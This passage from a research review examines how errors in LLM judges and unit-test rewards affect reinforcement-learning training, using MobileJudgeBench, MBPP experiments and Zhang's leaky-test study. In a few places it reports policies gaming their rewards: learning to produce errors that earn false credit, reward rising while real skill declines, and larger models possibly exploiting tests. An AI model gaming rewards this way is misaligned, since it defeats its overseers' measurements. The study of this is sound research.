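*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger set of judges, 30 in all, made by running six judging methods on five language models. In its benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, AI agents attempt tasks in Android apps. A judge reads the record of an attempt, usually with screenshots, and decides whether the whole task succeeded; there are no rubric criteria. Nine graduate students labelled 931 attempts, with two to four people on each, and found that 53% had succeeded.

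Wang and colleagues calculated success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, using the human labels and each judge's verdicts separately. They then measured how well each judge reproduced the human ranking of the 24 combinations and how far its success rates were from the human ones. The table shows how closely each agreement statistic tracked these two measures across the 30 judges.

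| Statistic | Correlation with ranking accuracy (95% interval) | Correlation with error in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 (0.66 to 0.92) | −0.72 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.89 (0.66 to 0.92) | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.91) | −0.79 |
| Recall (TPR) | 0.74 (0.43 to 0.85) | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 (−0.23 to 0.30) | −0.22 |

The first three statistics are indistinguishable here, as expected with labels split almost evenly. The study therefore can't show which to trust at a met rate of 90%, where they would often rank judges differently. It does give evidence against using precision alone. The most precise judge was correct for 92.3% of the attempts it called successful, but it identified only 63.8% of the real successes, so it badly underestimated several agents' success rates.

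These correlations are also probably higher than a prediction about new attempts would achieve, because Wang and colleagues measured the judges and ranked the agents on the same 931 attempts. A judge that makes few errors on those attempts can't get the agents' success rates on them very wrong. A stricter test would measure the judges on one set of attempts and rank the agents on another.

They also trained a phone agent, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, with four reward sources: a rule-based checker that inspects the state of the phone, and three versions of one judge, each run on a different language model. The rule-based checker also graded the final results, so it had an advantage as a reward. Accuracy in the table is agreement with the human labels on tasks from AndroidWorld, the benchmark they used for training.

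| Reward | Accuracy | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Higher accuracy went with better training results, but the gaps between the three language-model judges are small. Each figure for easy tasks comes from 183 attempts, so the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the attempts are independent. The reported computing time is also consistent with only one training run per reward.

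GPT-5.2 and Qwen are the most interesting pair because they have the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 93.7% for GPT-5.2 and 80.2% for Qwen. Of the 205 labelled AndroidWorld attempts, 78 succeeded. Together with the shared accuracy, these figures are enough to work out the two-by-two table for each model.

| | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 4 | 18 |
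| False negatives | 19 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Phi | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Youden's J | 0.72 | 0.79 |

GPT-5.2 is a stricter judge than Qwen and has higher precision, while Qwen scores higher on F1, kappa, phi and J. The policy trained with GPT-5.2 was ahead at the best checkpoint, by 2.7 points on the easy tasks and 1.5 on all tasks, but the two policies tied on all tasks at the final checkpoint. Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. If GPT-5.2's lead is real, it would be evidence against choosing a training judge by J.

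Phi may explain the near-tie. In the theory described earlier, the training signal from a binary reward depends on phi at the policy's success rate. With these error rates, phi is higher for GPT-5.2 when fewer than about 35% of attempts succeed, and higher for Qwen when more do. The two policies' success rates on easy tasks peaked at about 40% to 43%, so they may have spent much of training near the point where the two judges have equal phi.

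### Equal error rates, different results

Researchers can control a judge's errors exactly by starting with a reliable checker and corrupting its output. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes, as in a rubric with three equally weighted criteria. They scored the trained policies on 90 other problems, using the uncorrupted test results.

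They compared four patterns of error, each of which reversed 10% of the test results on average. The patterns differed only in which results they reversed together. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem.

| Which results change together | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests on all programs in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test on all programs in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
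| All tests on one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The TPR and TNR are 0.90 in all four patterns, so the expected two-by-two table is the same when the checkers are applied to the same programs. The checkers therefore can't be told apart by accuracy, F1, kappa, phi or J, yet Qwen's score fell by anywhere from less than one point to almost five. Errors did more damage when they affected programs in the same group differently. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but this result held for both models. The models differed on whether errors did more damage when they affected a whole program or single tests.

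This happens because GRPO compares responses within each group. When all the results in a group flip together, 90% of groups get the right rewards and 10% get reversed ones, so the average advantage keeps its direction and shrinks to 80% of its size. When results flip separately, nearly every group contains some errors, which can change the order of the programs.

A judge with a lower J can therefore train a better policy. Plesner and colleagues also reversed whole groups 30% of the time, which lowers J to 0.40, and the best score for Qwen3 8B averaged 0.880 over four runs. With separate errors at a rate of 10%, J is 0.80 and the best score was 0.854. Some runs with group errors lasted longer and so had more chances of a high score, but scores late in training were in the same order (about 0.87 and 0.85).

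Real judges don't reverse whole groups at random, and Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. Their experiment still exposes a weakness in most agreement studies of rubric judges. If experts label only one response per prompt, as the physicians did for Hisada and colleagues, the labels can't show whether a judge makes the same error on every response to a prompt or different errors on each.

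### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. They trained Qwen3 8B with 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates between 5% and 50%, with one run for nearly every combination. The best score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Among the ten pairs of settings that differ only by such a swap, the setting with more false negatives did better in six, worse in three and tied in one.

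Plesner and colleagues show that the design can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. A false-positive error made every program in a group pass every test, and a false-negative error made every program in the group fail. Either way, all the rewards were equal and the policy learned nothing from the group. If both errors happened at once, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the mix of training signals the same.

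Programs without a proper code block kept a fixed penalty, but this hardly changes the argument. The differences within the ten pairs, up to 0.026, roughly measure how much single runs vary by chance. Many of the gaps between judges in this literature are no larger.

The same paper's experiment with real judges suggests that false positives do more harm. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and 0.704 with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the tests that programs actually passed, but the smaller judge had lower precision. Its policy peaked early and then got worse while the reward from the judge kept rising. This looks like the decline that Yang and colleagues observed with rubric judges.

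There was only one run per judge, though, and precision is a poor way to compare the judges. Each judge scored its own policy's programs, and precision depends on the met rate, so the worse policy could partly explain the lower precision. Testing both judges on the same programs would have separated the judge's effect from the policy's.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much naturally occurring false positives hurt training. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, using either these tests or a much stricter set of about 105 per problem as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, which treated differences within 1.5 percentage points as too small to matter, and scored both versions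 on new problems with the stricter tests.

The policies trained with the stricter tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75, which is below the margin. The upper limit was also below the margin for models from two other families. False credit from the original tests raised the reward by 8.4 points during training but had no detectable effect on the policy's ability to solve new problems.

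This seems to conflict with the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which persistent false positives stopped learning early or destroyed it. The results may differ because the policies in Egashira's experiments learned to produce the errors that earned credit. In Zhang's runs, the share of false positives started near its long-run level and did not grow, and the models already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Many of the false positives may also have been harmless. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them for the first model and, weighting each by how often it occurred, could confirm that the program was wrong in only 48%.

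The study has no arm with false negatives, so it can't show which type of error harms training more. It used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the tests. A wrong program that passes three particular tests is also much less reusable than a vague sentence that a rubric judge credits on many prompts.

Zhang's study also includes one measurement that did predict how much false credit was given during training. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Across problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of false credit later given. For a rubric, experts could similarly check a sample of the untrained policy's credited responses, criterion by criterion. That would show where false credit is likely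 at the start, but only repeated checks during training could show whether the policy is learning to get more of it.
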